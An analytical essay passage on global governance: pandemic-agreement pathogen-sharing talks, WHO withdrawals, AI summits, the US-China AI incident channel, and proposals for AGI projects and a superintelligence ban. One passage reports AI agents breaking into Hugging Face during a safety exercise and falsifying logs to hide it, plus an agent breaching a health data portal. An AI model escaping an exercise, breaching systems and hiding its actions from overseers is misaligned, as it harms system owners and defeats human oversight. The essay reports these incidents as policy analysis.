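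Negotiators considered both models at the July meeting but chose neither. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that almost every regional group that spoke at the opening in September asked for standard contracts. The EU did not speak. Negotiators then made some progress on narrower points. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), from a group that supports the developing countries' position, reports that they were close to defining the covered pathogens by both a list and a set of criteria.

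Countries did not agree on how quickly they must report a pathogen. Many governments, mostly of rich countries, wanted notification within 24 hours of identifying it. Others wanted to assess the risk first, since a virus found in remote wildlife may pose no immediate danger to people. One delegate from a developing country told Ramakrishnan that developing countries could not accept a duty to share while rich countries refused contracts and early benefits. The dispute over vaccines therefore weakens the warning system that would protect everyone.

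The 2–13 November meeting ended without an annex. Members repeated their commitment to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The agreement will then need 60 ratifications to enter into force. The WHO's tobacco treaty needed only 40 and entered into force 21 months after its adoption. A similar pace from May 2027 would bring the Pandemic Agreement into force in early 2029.

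Fearon's argument about patience helps explain the delay. Marco Marani and colleagues estimated in 2021 that a pandemic as severe as COVID-19 has about a 2% chance of starting in any year. A government that expects the rules to last for decades may accept a 2% risk that a pandemic comes before they are in place, in exchange for better terms. But the risk adds up over several such delays, and delay causes other problems. Anne-Claire Amprou, the French diplomat who helped lead the original talks and was put forward in November to co-chair the new ones, warns in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) that when negotiations run long, the people who understand them leave.

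Supporters of either model could try to win a vote instead. Sassmannshausen (2026) reports in *Reclaiming 'Health Sovereignty'* that Ilona Kickbusch, a specialist in health diplomacy, sees states at the UN increasingly voting rather than seeking consensus. However, a majority that outvoted the EU, Britain and Japan could not make them ratify, and without them the agreement would lack many of the countries that make vaccines.

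### Two members leave

The United States left the WHO on 22 January 2026, a year after giving notice. Donald Trump had begun the same process in 2020, but Joe Biden cancelled it. In his 2025 order, Trump blamed the WHO for mishandling COVID-19, failing to reform and giving in to political pressure from its members. He also complained that China paid far less despite its much larger population. China did pay far less in total, though most of the American money was voluntary. The WHO's constitution has no withdrawal clause, but when the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave, provided the country gave a year's notice and paid its dues. The United States left with about $260 million of its dues unpaid.

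President Javier Milei announced in February 2025 that Argentina would leave the WHO too, citing national sovereignty and the long lockdown of 2020. His government said in March 2026 that the withdrawal had taken effect. Unlike the United States, Argentina had not reserved a right to withdraw, so its legal route out was less clear. No wave of exits has followed, which is consistent with how rare withdrawals generally are.

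The American exit did much more damage to the budget. The United States had given about $1.3 billion in 2022–23, more than any other country. The WHO had proposed a core budget of $5.3 billion for 2026–27, but members approved $4.2 billion, along with a 20% rise in their fees (WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025)). In November 2025 the organisation said it expected to lose nearly a quarter of its staff by mid-2026. Under the members' plan, fees will cover half of the core budget by 2030–31, according to PAHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly concludes*. This should make the WHO less vulnerable to losing a single donor, but it will be smaller when it has to run the new system.

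The United States could still join the Pandemic Agreement, which is open to all states. Even if it stayed out, American companies could sign contracts with the WHO, but the US government could stop them from exporting the doses they had promised.

### Samples for aid

The Trump administration is seeking pathogen samples directly from other governments. In September 2025 it published a strategy that replaces much of its health aid with agreements between governments, and more than a dozen African countries had signed one by early 2026. Kenya signed first and was promised up to $1.6 billion over five years. The agreements include commitments to share information about outbreaks, and the administration has sought separate terms on samples. Under a draft of those terms, governments would reportedly send samples within days of a request and keep doing so for up to 25 years, much longer than the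 aid would last.

These deals are attractive because they pay for clinics and HIV drugs now, while the WHO annex has so far delivered nothing. Paramoer notes that recent American aid cuts exposed how much African health systems depend on outside money, so a government may find an offer hard to refuse. Zimbabwe nonetheless broke off talks in early 2026 on a deal worth $367 million, objecting that it would have to hand over samples with no guarantee of access to the resulting medicines.

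Such deals could give the United States early warning and samples from the countries that sign, which is part of what the WHO system would provide. Unlike that system, they reserve no vaccines for the country that shares a sample or for its neighbours.

Deals that get pathogen samples to American companies also weaken developing countries' bargaining position in Geneva, even though each government may gain from its own deal. A company needs a pathogen from only one source. Suppose an outbreak reaches five countries, and each independently has a 30% chance of having such a deal. The chance that at least one of them will supply the companies is then 83%, and if one does, the others will achieve little by refusing.

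The Pandemic Agreement would not automatically override these deals, because it leaves obligations under other international agreements intact. Negotiators could limit the damage by making the duty to share benefits depend on using the pathogen, however a company obtained it. That would work only if they could trace the data and persuade manufacturers to sign. American companies would have little reason to sign unless large buyers elsewhere insisted.

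## Talks on advanced AI among states, 2023 to 2026

Governments have no treaty text on the most dangerous kinds of AI comparable to the one the pandemic negotiators are debating. They have held four large summits since 2023, and the United States and China have begun to talk directly. The main AI treaty so far, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2024, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and lets its parties exclude their national security work.

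### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They promised to study the risks together but accepted no limits on what they or their companies could build.

| Summit | What governments agreed | Leading AI countries that did not sign |
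|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | To cooperate on research into severe risks | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 | To work on thresholds for severe risks | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | To make AI inclusive, ethical and sustainable | United States, Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | To cooperate voluntarily on access, skills and growth | None |

At the Seoul summit, companies promised more than governments did. Sixteen developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu, promised to publish the levels of risk they considered intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. Governments had planned to propose their own thresholds by the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contained no thresholds.

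The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and warned that heavy regulation could kill a growing industry. Britain had nearly the opposite objection to the summit's declaration, and refused to sign because it thought the text contained too little on national security and too little practical detail on how to govern AI.

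In New Delhi the United States signed the summit declaration, along with China and more than 80 others, while the head of its delegation said that it totally rejected global governance of AI. It could do both because the declaration was voluntary and committed its signatories to very little. The number of signatories had roughly tripled since Bletchley Park, but catastrophic risk had become a minor part of the agenda because the hosts had other priorities. France used its summit to announce €109 billion of investment in AI, and India wanted poorer countries to get more access to computing power. The wider agenda has some merit, since countries that build no advanced models get little from a meeting about restraining them.

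### Testing institutes and the United Nations

Technical cooperation has held up better as the political mood has changed. Britain and the United States announced government institutes for testing advanced AI around the time of the Bletchley summit, and other governments followed. In November 2024 nine countries and the EU held the first meeting of a network of these institutes in San Francisco. The members, which do not include China, have since tested the same models together in several languages, partly to learn why their results differ.

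The institutes' names have changed with the politics. In 2025 Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name, and the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with the added job of resisting foreign regulation of American technology. That December the network also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

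The network of AI institutes, like the nuclear test monitoring network, only measures, which may help it last. But seismometers can detect an explosion across a border, while the institutes mostly need a company's cooperation to test a model before release.

The UN General Assembly created two more bodies in August 2025. A scientific panel of 40 experts summarises research on AI each year without prescribing policy. A yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027, lets governments discuss the subject and ends with a summary by its chairs. Neither body can make binding decisions. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach and said that governing AI was not the UN's business.

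Nothing in the panel's present mandate supports the charge of overreach, though that could change. China, by contrast, favours the UN. When asked in September 2026 whether talks with Washington were enough to govern AI, its foreign ministry said that the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). A leading role for the UN suits China, which has good relations with many developing countries in the General Assembly and has proposed a world AI cooperation organisation headquartered in Shanghai.

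### Geneva in 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva the following May. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the large American delegation arrived with high hopes. The Chinese side treated the danger of runaway AI as academic and soon turned the discussion to American export controls on chips, according to the newspaper's *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

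In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed on one point, that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included it in their accounts of the meeting, according to *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí duy trì*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai. Neither gave up much, since neither is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision, and nobody can check whether they keep the promise. Sullivan valued it mainly as proof that the two countries could agree on anything about AI.

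Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks, but it showed little interest until the spring of 2026. Anthropic then announced Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company held it back from general release. The announcement alarmed officials in both capitals, and they quietly discussed an emergency channel for AI before Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May.

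Later, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia has since said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes both episodes. They did far less damage than a catastrophe would, so they are some evidence that a near miss can get governments to talk, though it is unclear whether one can get them to accept limits.

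### The channel agreed in Washington

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. The United States proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents that threaten national security, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. China's commerce ministry called the talks the two countries' first AI dialogue under their trade consultations, Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

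Trump and Xi approved the idea at their summit in Washington later that week. In a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind. Mint reported that the White House said Xi had agreed to the term, while Beijing said only that it respected the American wording.

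Neither government defined an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would staff each end of the line. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects both sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's colleague Melanie Sisson would distinguish accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks with AI.

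A Chinese account of the agenda is more detailed. In Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ["What will the US and China discuss in their November AI dialogue?"], people close to the Chinese negotiators say the two sides first need to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how fast and in what detail, and what should happen if a government fails to report one. That last item would go beyond a telephone line and bring the arrangement closer to a treaty. No American official has publicly endorsed that item.

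Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a government can pass on only what it knows. Both countries would therefore need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and they would need technical staff to assess the reports. On this view, much of the work on the channel is domestic, and an American government that dislikes regulating AI companies would have to accept some regulation of them.

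Putting the AI talks inside the trade consultations gives them senior officials and a regular timetable. It also exposes them to trade disputes, and the current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027.

### What happened in November

The two governments sent mixed signals before the leaders met again in Shenzhen. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The same day Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said there had been talks "at a technical level" but nothing to announce (IANS, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*, 2026). Six days later the Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

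Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first promise is much broader, since it would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might cover only the start of a war. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks.

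The Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (volny.centrum.cz) notes that the Chinese account says AI should stay under human control but mentions no limits on weapons. It also asks whether a commander would have to approve every strike or just the operation as a whole. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The two leaders' joint declaration with Vladimir Putin did not mention AI, according to the Greek news site Newsbomb.

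Taiwan's United Daily News reported that both governments had confirmed the promised dialogue for 27 November. As of early December, neither appears to have announced that it took place or published terms for the incident channel. The White House may have meant the Shenzhen summit itself when it promised an exchange by November, in which case it can say it kept that promise. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

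The record of military talks is clearer. Defence officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and a working group on dangerous encounters at sea met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) adds that a memorandum on preventing accidents is still unfinished, partly because American officials disagree among themselves.

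### Why Trump won't slow down, and what Xi wants

After the September summit, Trump said that the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and that a country in the lead does not open its work to others. He added that China wanted to stop American progress because it was behind, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

Bessent says that AI attacks come from dangerous, mostly Chinese models, and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. After Shenzhen, Trump said he was open to reasonable rules, but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", and that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).

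At the same summit Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. A sovereigntist can consistently accept an understanding between two leaders, which either can drop, and refuse a standing body that might outvote American voters. The claim about defence is weaker. A lead may help against foreign attackers, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on American models, and a one-year lead would not have stopped them.

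Xi asked in Shenzhen for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said that the technology must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China has an interest in this position because a country that is behind loses less from a general slowdown than the leader does, and because talks about shared danger give it a chance to complain about export controls. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that China needs to stop the "spiral" of new controls.

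Xi may still be sincere, since Chinese hospitals and power stations are as exposed to a runaway agent as American ones, and the Communist Party has always been wary of things it does not control. But Chinese officials dismissed the same danger in 2024, when taking it seriously would have helped an American proposal. A Chinese rule requiring the country's own companies to report serious incidents to Washington as well as Beijing would be better evidence of a change of mind.

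The deadlock resembles the one in the 1946 negotiations. Each side thinks the other's proposal would either lock in the present balance in its rival's favour or overturn it. Chris McGuire, a former American official, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes it harder for either side to settle. Chan thinks the American lead helps in one way, because Trump's confidence in it makes him more willing to talk.

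### How far ahead is the United States?

Trump gave no source for his estimate of a year or more, and published measurements differ from it and from one another. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, December 2026) uses scores on a broad set of tests to compare the best closed models on public sale with the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

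*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found a wider gap in one field, attacking and defending computer systems. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. Bessent said China was "probably many years behind" on chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

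| Who | What they compare | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | AI in general, with no method given | 12–18 months |
| Raschka | Best open-weight model, which is Chinese, with the best closed models on sale | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Open-weight models with the best models, on cyber ability | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, November | A very large Chinese data centre with the largest in the world | 7% of the capacity |
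| Bessent | Chip making | "Many years" |

People disagree partly because they have different information. Raschka could test only models on sale, but American companies have stronger ones they have not released, as Anthropic's decision on Mythos showed, and a president may know about those. Chinese companies may be holding some back too, though the best Chinese models tend to reach the public quickly.

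The measured gap also depends on the test. Developers can train a model to do well on familiar tests, and a company that is behind can learn from a rival's published research and its models' answers. This probably closes the gap faster on common tasks than on difficult ones such as breaking into a well-defended network. Cyber ability is also closer to what worries the two governments, so six or seven months may be the more useful figure for them.

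Data centre capacity indicates the ability to build and run future models. If computing capacity at the Chinese site tripled every year, it would take about two years and five months to reach the American site's current level. The models themselves are not that far apart, because a developer can make up for scarce computing with better methods, borrow ideas from the leader, or rent capacity abroad. The November chip rules are meant to prevent such renting. Comparing single sites may also exaggerate the difference between the countries, since each has many more.

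A rival can also stay the same number of months behind while the gap in ability grows. If the best models gain one point a month on some scale, a rival three months behind is three points lower. If progress speeds up to four points a month, a rival still three months behind is twelve points lower.

The lead in released models is therefore probably closer to six months than to eighteen. Trump could still be right about unreleased models, and the shortage of chips could widen the gap as companies need more computing power to improve and run their models. Capability is already concentrated in another sense, since a few companies in two countries build nearly all the strongest models. But neither country can yet ignore the other, which is presumably why their talks continue.

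### What a hotline can do by itself

Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, describes the kind of situation the channel is meant for. AI agents get into sensitive systems in China or the United States, and the other government has to show that it did not send them. Both countries would have little time, as in the crisis that led to the Cold War hotline.

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington took almost twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Nikita Khrushchev. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct teleprinter link the next year. In June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty by mistake, President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that aircraft leaving an American carrier were going only to help the ship. Soviet forces could watch the aircraft to confirm this.

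An AI incident is harder to check from outside. Suppose Beijing finds an American agent inside its power grid and thinks there is a 30% chance that this is a deliberate attack. Washington calls to say that it was an accident. If Washington would say this either way, the chance is still 30%. Now suppose Washington also sends technical details that let Chinese engineers find and remove the agent. If it would do so in 90% of accidents but only 20% of deliberate attacks, the chance of a deliberate attack falls to about 9%.

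As with arms inspections, the details that reassure other governments are the ones a government least wants to share, because they may show how its models work or where its systems are weak. Triolo similarly says that the AI channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

A message also has to reach the right people. In January 1995 Norway notified Russia before launching a research rocket, but nobody passed the notice to the Russian radar crews. They took the rocket for a possible missile, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin. A channel for messages about AI that ends at a finance ministry could fail in the same way if the messages never reach the people who protect the power grid.

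China has also been reluctant to talk during crises. American diplomats struggled to reach anyone in authority after a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in 2001. In February 2023 China's defence minister refused a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Beijing tends to see talking as a favour that it can withdraw when the other side misbehaves. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue for making talks a habit before a crisis occurs. Routine contact would probably help, but Beijing has cut off routine military contact before, including after an American politician visited Taiwan in 2022.

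This record contains no evidence that a hotline restrains a government that has already decided what to do. Jimmy Carter used the link to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, but the Soviet army stayed for nine years. The AI channel likewise sets no limit on what either country may build, and it would not reveal a secret project or slow a race. The Straits Times quotes Chan as calling an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

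Cold War communication worked best when the two sides had agreed in advance what to report. Under a 1988 agreement, each side gives the other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile tests, including where the missile will take off and land. The other side can check the notice against its own radar data. Russia promised to keep sending these notices even when it suspended New START in 2023. A similar rule for AI could begin by requiring notice of safety exercises that might let agents reach the open internet. The agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped from such an exercise. Advance notice need not reveal how the model works.

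## Proposals to settle terms before one party leads decisively in AI

Some researchers want governments to agree on who may build the most powerful AI, who will own it and how to share its benefits before any country is strong enough to ignore the others. Such an agreement would go much further than the present talks between Washington and Beijing. Most of the proposals concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, and superintelligence, which would far exceed the best people. Some would have countries build these systems together, and others would have them stop for years. No government has adopted any of the proposals.

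### How Intelsat shared a technology the United States led

The Baruch Plan for atomic energy is a discouraging precedent for joint ownership. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, recommends a more successful one. The paper, from a research group called Forethought that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how the United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 to own and run a worldwide network of communications satellites.

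The United States could have built a global communications satellite network alone. It was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites. It wanted a network that reached poor countries, partly to keep them from turning communist, but the one that the telephone company AT&T was planning would have served mainly rich countries. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to build a global system with other nations, before American officials had a serious plan for how to share it.

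Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the system, estimated from long-distance telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5% however many countries joined. But 14 kinds of important decision also needed another 12.5% of the votes from other members. If members could not agree on a budget, contract or launch within 60 days, this extra requirement fell to 8.5%, exactly the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. The Europeans could delay such decisions but not block them forever, and the United States always needed some allied support to pass them.

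The allies received a return on their investment, free access to the system's inventions and technical data, and the right to own their ground stations. Their companies could win contracts if they were competitive on price and quality. European governments had considered threatening to build a rival network but lacked the technology, so they bargained as a bloc and obtained a promise of new terms later. Those terms, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40%, began to move management away from COMSAT and made it easier to set up regional systems.

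Intelsat's satellites covered every continent by 1969. The Soviet rival, Intersputnik, started two years later and stayed small. Intelsat became a private company in 2001, after competition from cables and other satellites had weakened it and the end of the Cold War had reduced American interest in it.

The United States kept its promise to give up control, which leading countries rarely do. But it had expected its technical lead to shrink, so it gave up influence it would probably have lost anyway in exchange for speed and early control. It also needed other countries to allow ground stations on their territory. A country that expects its lead in AI to grow would be giving up much more. MacAskill and Hadshar accept that this could make the United States less willing to make a similar deal, and that AGI would have far more important military uses than the satellites did.

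### An AGI project with an American majority

MacAskill and Hadshar left the details of an AGI project open. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes details and includes a draft treaty, but says many of the specifics are probably wrong. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are home to essential parts of the chip industry.

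| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries that agree not to train the most advanced models | 10% |
| Later investors, including companies | 23% |

Only countries could vote. The United States could decide ordinary questions alone, but major ones would need two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founders, so it would have to persuade at least five of the other eight. Major questions include what goals to train into the AI, when to put it to use and whether to release the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If companies bought the full 23% of shares available to them and the vote count excluded those shares, the United States would have about 68% of the votes. That would meet the two-thirds vote requirement, but it would still need the support of five other founders on major questions.

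The project would hire existing AI companies and pay for much larger training runs than they could otherwise afford. Its members would ban such training everywhere else on their territory. Countries outside the project that also stopped such training would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, a share of the equity and a promise that nobody would use the AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that continued the training would lose all trade in AI products.

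Physical safeguards are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once it has produced AGI. Half the data centres would be in other member countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the model weights and give each founder a piece of the key, so that unlocking them would require at least two thirds of the founders. These measures address the commitment problem more directly than a promise, but they would fail if the United States had secretly copied the model or had enough chips of its own to train another.

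China could join later but would not be a founder, because Forethought presumes the United States would not accept it as one. Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips, would also be left out of the founding group to make China more likely to join. China would still be giving up its own programme for a minority share in one that its main rival controls. The Soviet Union turned down a similar position in 1946, when it had far less to give up.

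Like Intelsat, the project would begin under temporary terms, with a permanent agreement due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's second negotiation helped its smaller members because the American lead had narrowed. A second negotiation after AGI might instead hurt smaller members if the leader's advantage has grown.

### Buying shares instead of signing a treaty

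*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes a model much closer to present arrangements. Companies would go on developing AGI under their home country's laws, but people, pension funds and governments worldwide could buy shares in them. Even rival governments could invest, perhaps up to a limit such as 20% per country. The home government would promise not to nationalise the companies or force foreigners to sell.

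Bostrom mainly argues that property law already exists and works fairly well, whereas a new international body would take years to set up and might work badly. Rich and powerful people in many countries would also have reason to resist a government seizing an AGI company, because they would lose money. Companies could strengthen the promise by spreading their data centres across several countries. A group of governments could also hold digital keys, and the machines would run only while enough of those governments kept sending a signal.

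One objection is that shareholding would be very unequal because wealth is. Bostrom replies that an American government project would exclude almost 96% of the world's people. He puts the Gini coefficient of world share ownership at about 0.90–0.92, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means one person owns everything. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would be more unequal, at 0.96.

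Owning shares does not always bring much control. In Bostrom's example, ordinary shares carry one vote each, while special shares, which founders might hold, carry 1,000. If 1% of a company's shares were special shares held by founders and the rest were ordinary shares held by others, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom gives these ratios only as an illustration and would like both profits and votes to be widely spread. However, founders who now control their companies have little reason to agree to that.

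Open investment needs less public money than an Intelsat for AGI, and it needs no treaty. But a treaty organisation might seem more legitimate and might spare foreign members from American taxes on their profits. Bostrom also accepts that the United States could sell shares to foreigners while refusing to sell them its best AI, and that rivals would therefore probably keep their own programmes. Open investment might make those programmes a little less urgent, but it is better suited to sharing the wealth from AGI than to protecting countries from its dangers.

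### A split that both sides would accept

Shares in a company are one way to divide the gains from AI, and a direct agreement between governments is another. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that the United States and China should consider such an agreement while neither knows who would win a race. Behind this veil of uncertainty, both sides can gain from a deal because either might lose.

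In Forethought's example, the winner of a race would control 10,000 units of future resources and the loser 1. Each side values every tenfold increase equally, so going from 1 unit to 10 is as good as going from 1,000 to 10,000. If each side is equally likely to win, racing is worth as much to each as a guaranteed 100 units. An even split would give each side 5,000, which is far better for both than racing.

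| Stronger side's chance of winning | Guaranteed amount it values as much as the race | Accepts 5,000? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | Yes |
| 90% | 3,981 | Yes |
| 95% | 6,310 | No |
| 99% | 9,120 | No |

The stronger side refuses an even split once its chance of winning passes about 92%, but an unequal deal is still possible. At 95%, the weaker side would accept anything above about 1.6 units, and both sides would prefer a deal that gives the stronger side 7,000 units and the weaker side 3,000 over racing.

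The 92% figure depends heavily on how much governments dislike risk. A country that valued resources in proportion to their amount would refuse an even split if it thought its chance of winning was above 50%. One that valued them by their square root, an assumption between that and Forethought's, would refuse above about 70%. Leaders who badly want to come first may be closer to these two cases than to Forethought's.

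The two sides also have to roughly agree on their odds of winning. If each believed it had a 95% chance, each would demand at least 6,310 of the 10,000 units, so no split would satisfy both. Estimates of the American lead in AI already differ widely, so such disagreement is quite likely.

Forethought shows that waiting tends to reduce the gains from a deal. At even odds, 9,800 of the 10,000 units are left over after each side has received what the race is worth to it. If news moved the odds to 90–10 in either direction, only about 6,000 would be left. The weaker side could therefore offer the stronger one a better share to settle early, and both would still come out ahead. But they would have to agree on a division of those 9,800 units that would last a very long time, and Fearon's model suggests that patient states hold out for better terms in such bargains.

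### Keeping the deal, and regretting it

The same arithmetic applies after the two sides have signed. Suppose one of them could break an even split and try to take everything, but would end up with 1 unit if it failed. In Forethought's example, it would keep the agreement until its chance of success reached about 92%. A veil of uncertainty does not solve this commitment problem.

Forethought suggests that the two powers could grow at the same pace and retaliate against small violations, so that neither came close to a decisive lead. Each side would have to see what the other was doing, but the most important advances might be easy to hide. Advanced AI might also make promises more binding. Each country could install AI systems that would punish it for breaking the agreement, or the two could jointly build an AI-controlled force strong enough to police them both. But neither could easily check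 that the other's system would do what its designers claimed, and leaders may not trust such strange and untested systems. Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work, but is more hopeful than not.

Even a deal that held might be a mistake. Governments would be dividing resources they barely understand, on the advice of AI systems they might not fully trust. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold them almost at once for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. Forethought therefore considers limits on how much anyone may sign away, and ways to cancel a deal that was clearly unwise when the parties made it.

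If an agreement between governments allows withdrawal for honest mistakes, a country that has become strong and regrets its promise can use the same provision to leave. Agreements that expire after a fixed time have a similar weakness, because both sides have reason to race for a better position before the next negotiation. Forethought argues that deals made before one party leads would benefit those who make them and hurt nobody, but if the United States and China divided the future between them, other countries could fairly object that some of it was theirs.

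### A draft ban on superintelligence

All these schemes assume that somebody will build AGI fairly soon. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes that governments prevent that, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with anything like present methods to cause human extinction. They have drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead, and they hope nearly every other country would join.

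The draft forbids any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations, somewhat less than developers used for several well-known models of 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, would have to keep them in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to many universities and small companies.

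The treaty would also restrict research into better methods of building AI, a restriction Scher and colleagues call regrettable but necessary. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, and anyone could train it without approval.

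Countries would rely on their own intelligence agencies as well as on inspectors, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers. A country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if the treaty's executive council agreed by consensus. Since the United States and China would be the council's first members, either could apparently block an inspection of itself, though they would still have monitors at each other's declared data centres. A superpower would probably insist on this consensus rule, which resembles the veto that Baruch wanted to abolish.

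If everything else failed, members of the treaty could sabotage or bomb a project trying to build superintelligence, and the others would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues argue that countries would do this anyway if they understood the danger, and that including the provision in the treaty makes the threat clearer and allows some limits on such attacks. A government that doubts the danger would see the provision as permission for its rivals to attack. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that the treaty would mean giving up the American lead, forgoing useful technology and risking leaks of secrets, and that no government is yet ready to sign it.

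### When should a limit end?

Under the draft treaty, restrictions would last until the world could build superintelligence safely. Possible signs of this include years of success in making AI systems reliably do what people intend, and strong controls on misuse. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) reviewed eight arms control and environmental agreements and found none that defined what success would end the agreement. Finke thinks governments will hesitate to accept a limit without some idea of how it will end.

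Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO sign an agreement with a similar cap on training. The signatories would set up an organisation to propose conditions for raising the cap, and would have five years to agree on them. If they failed, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

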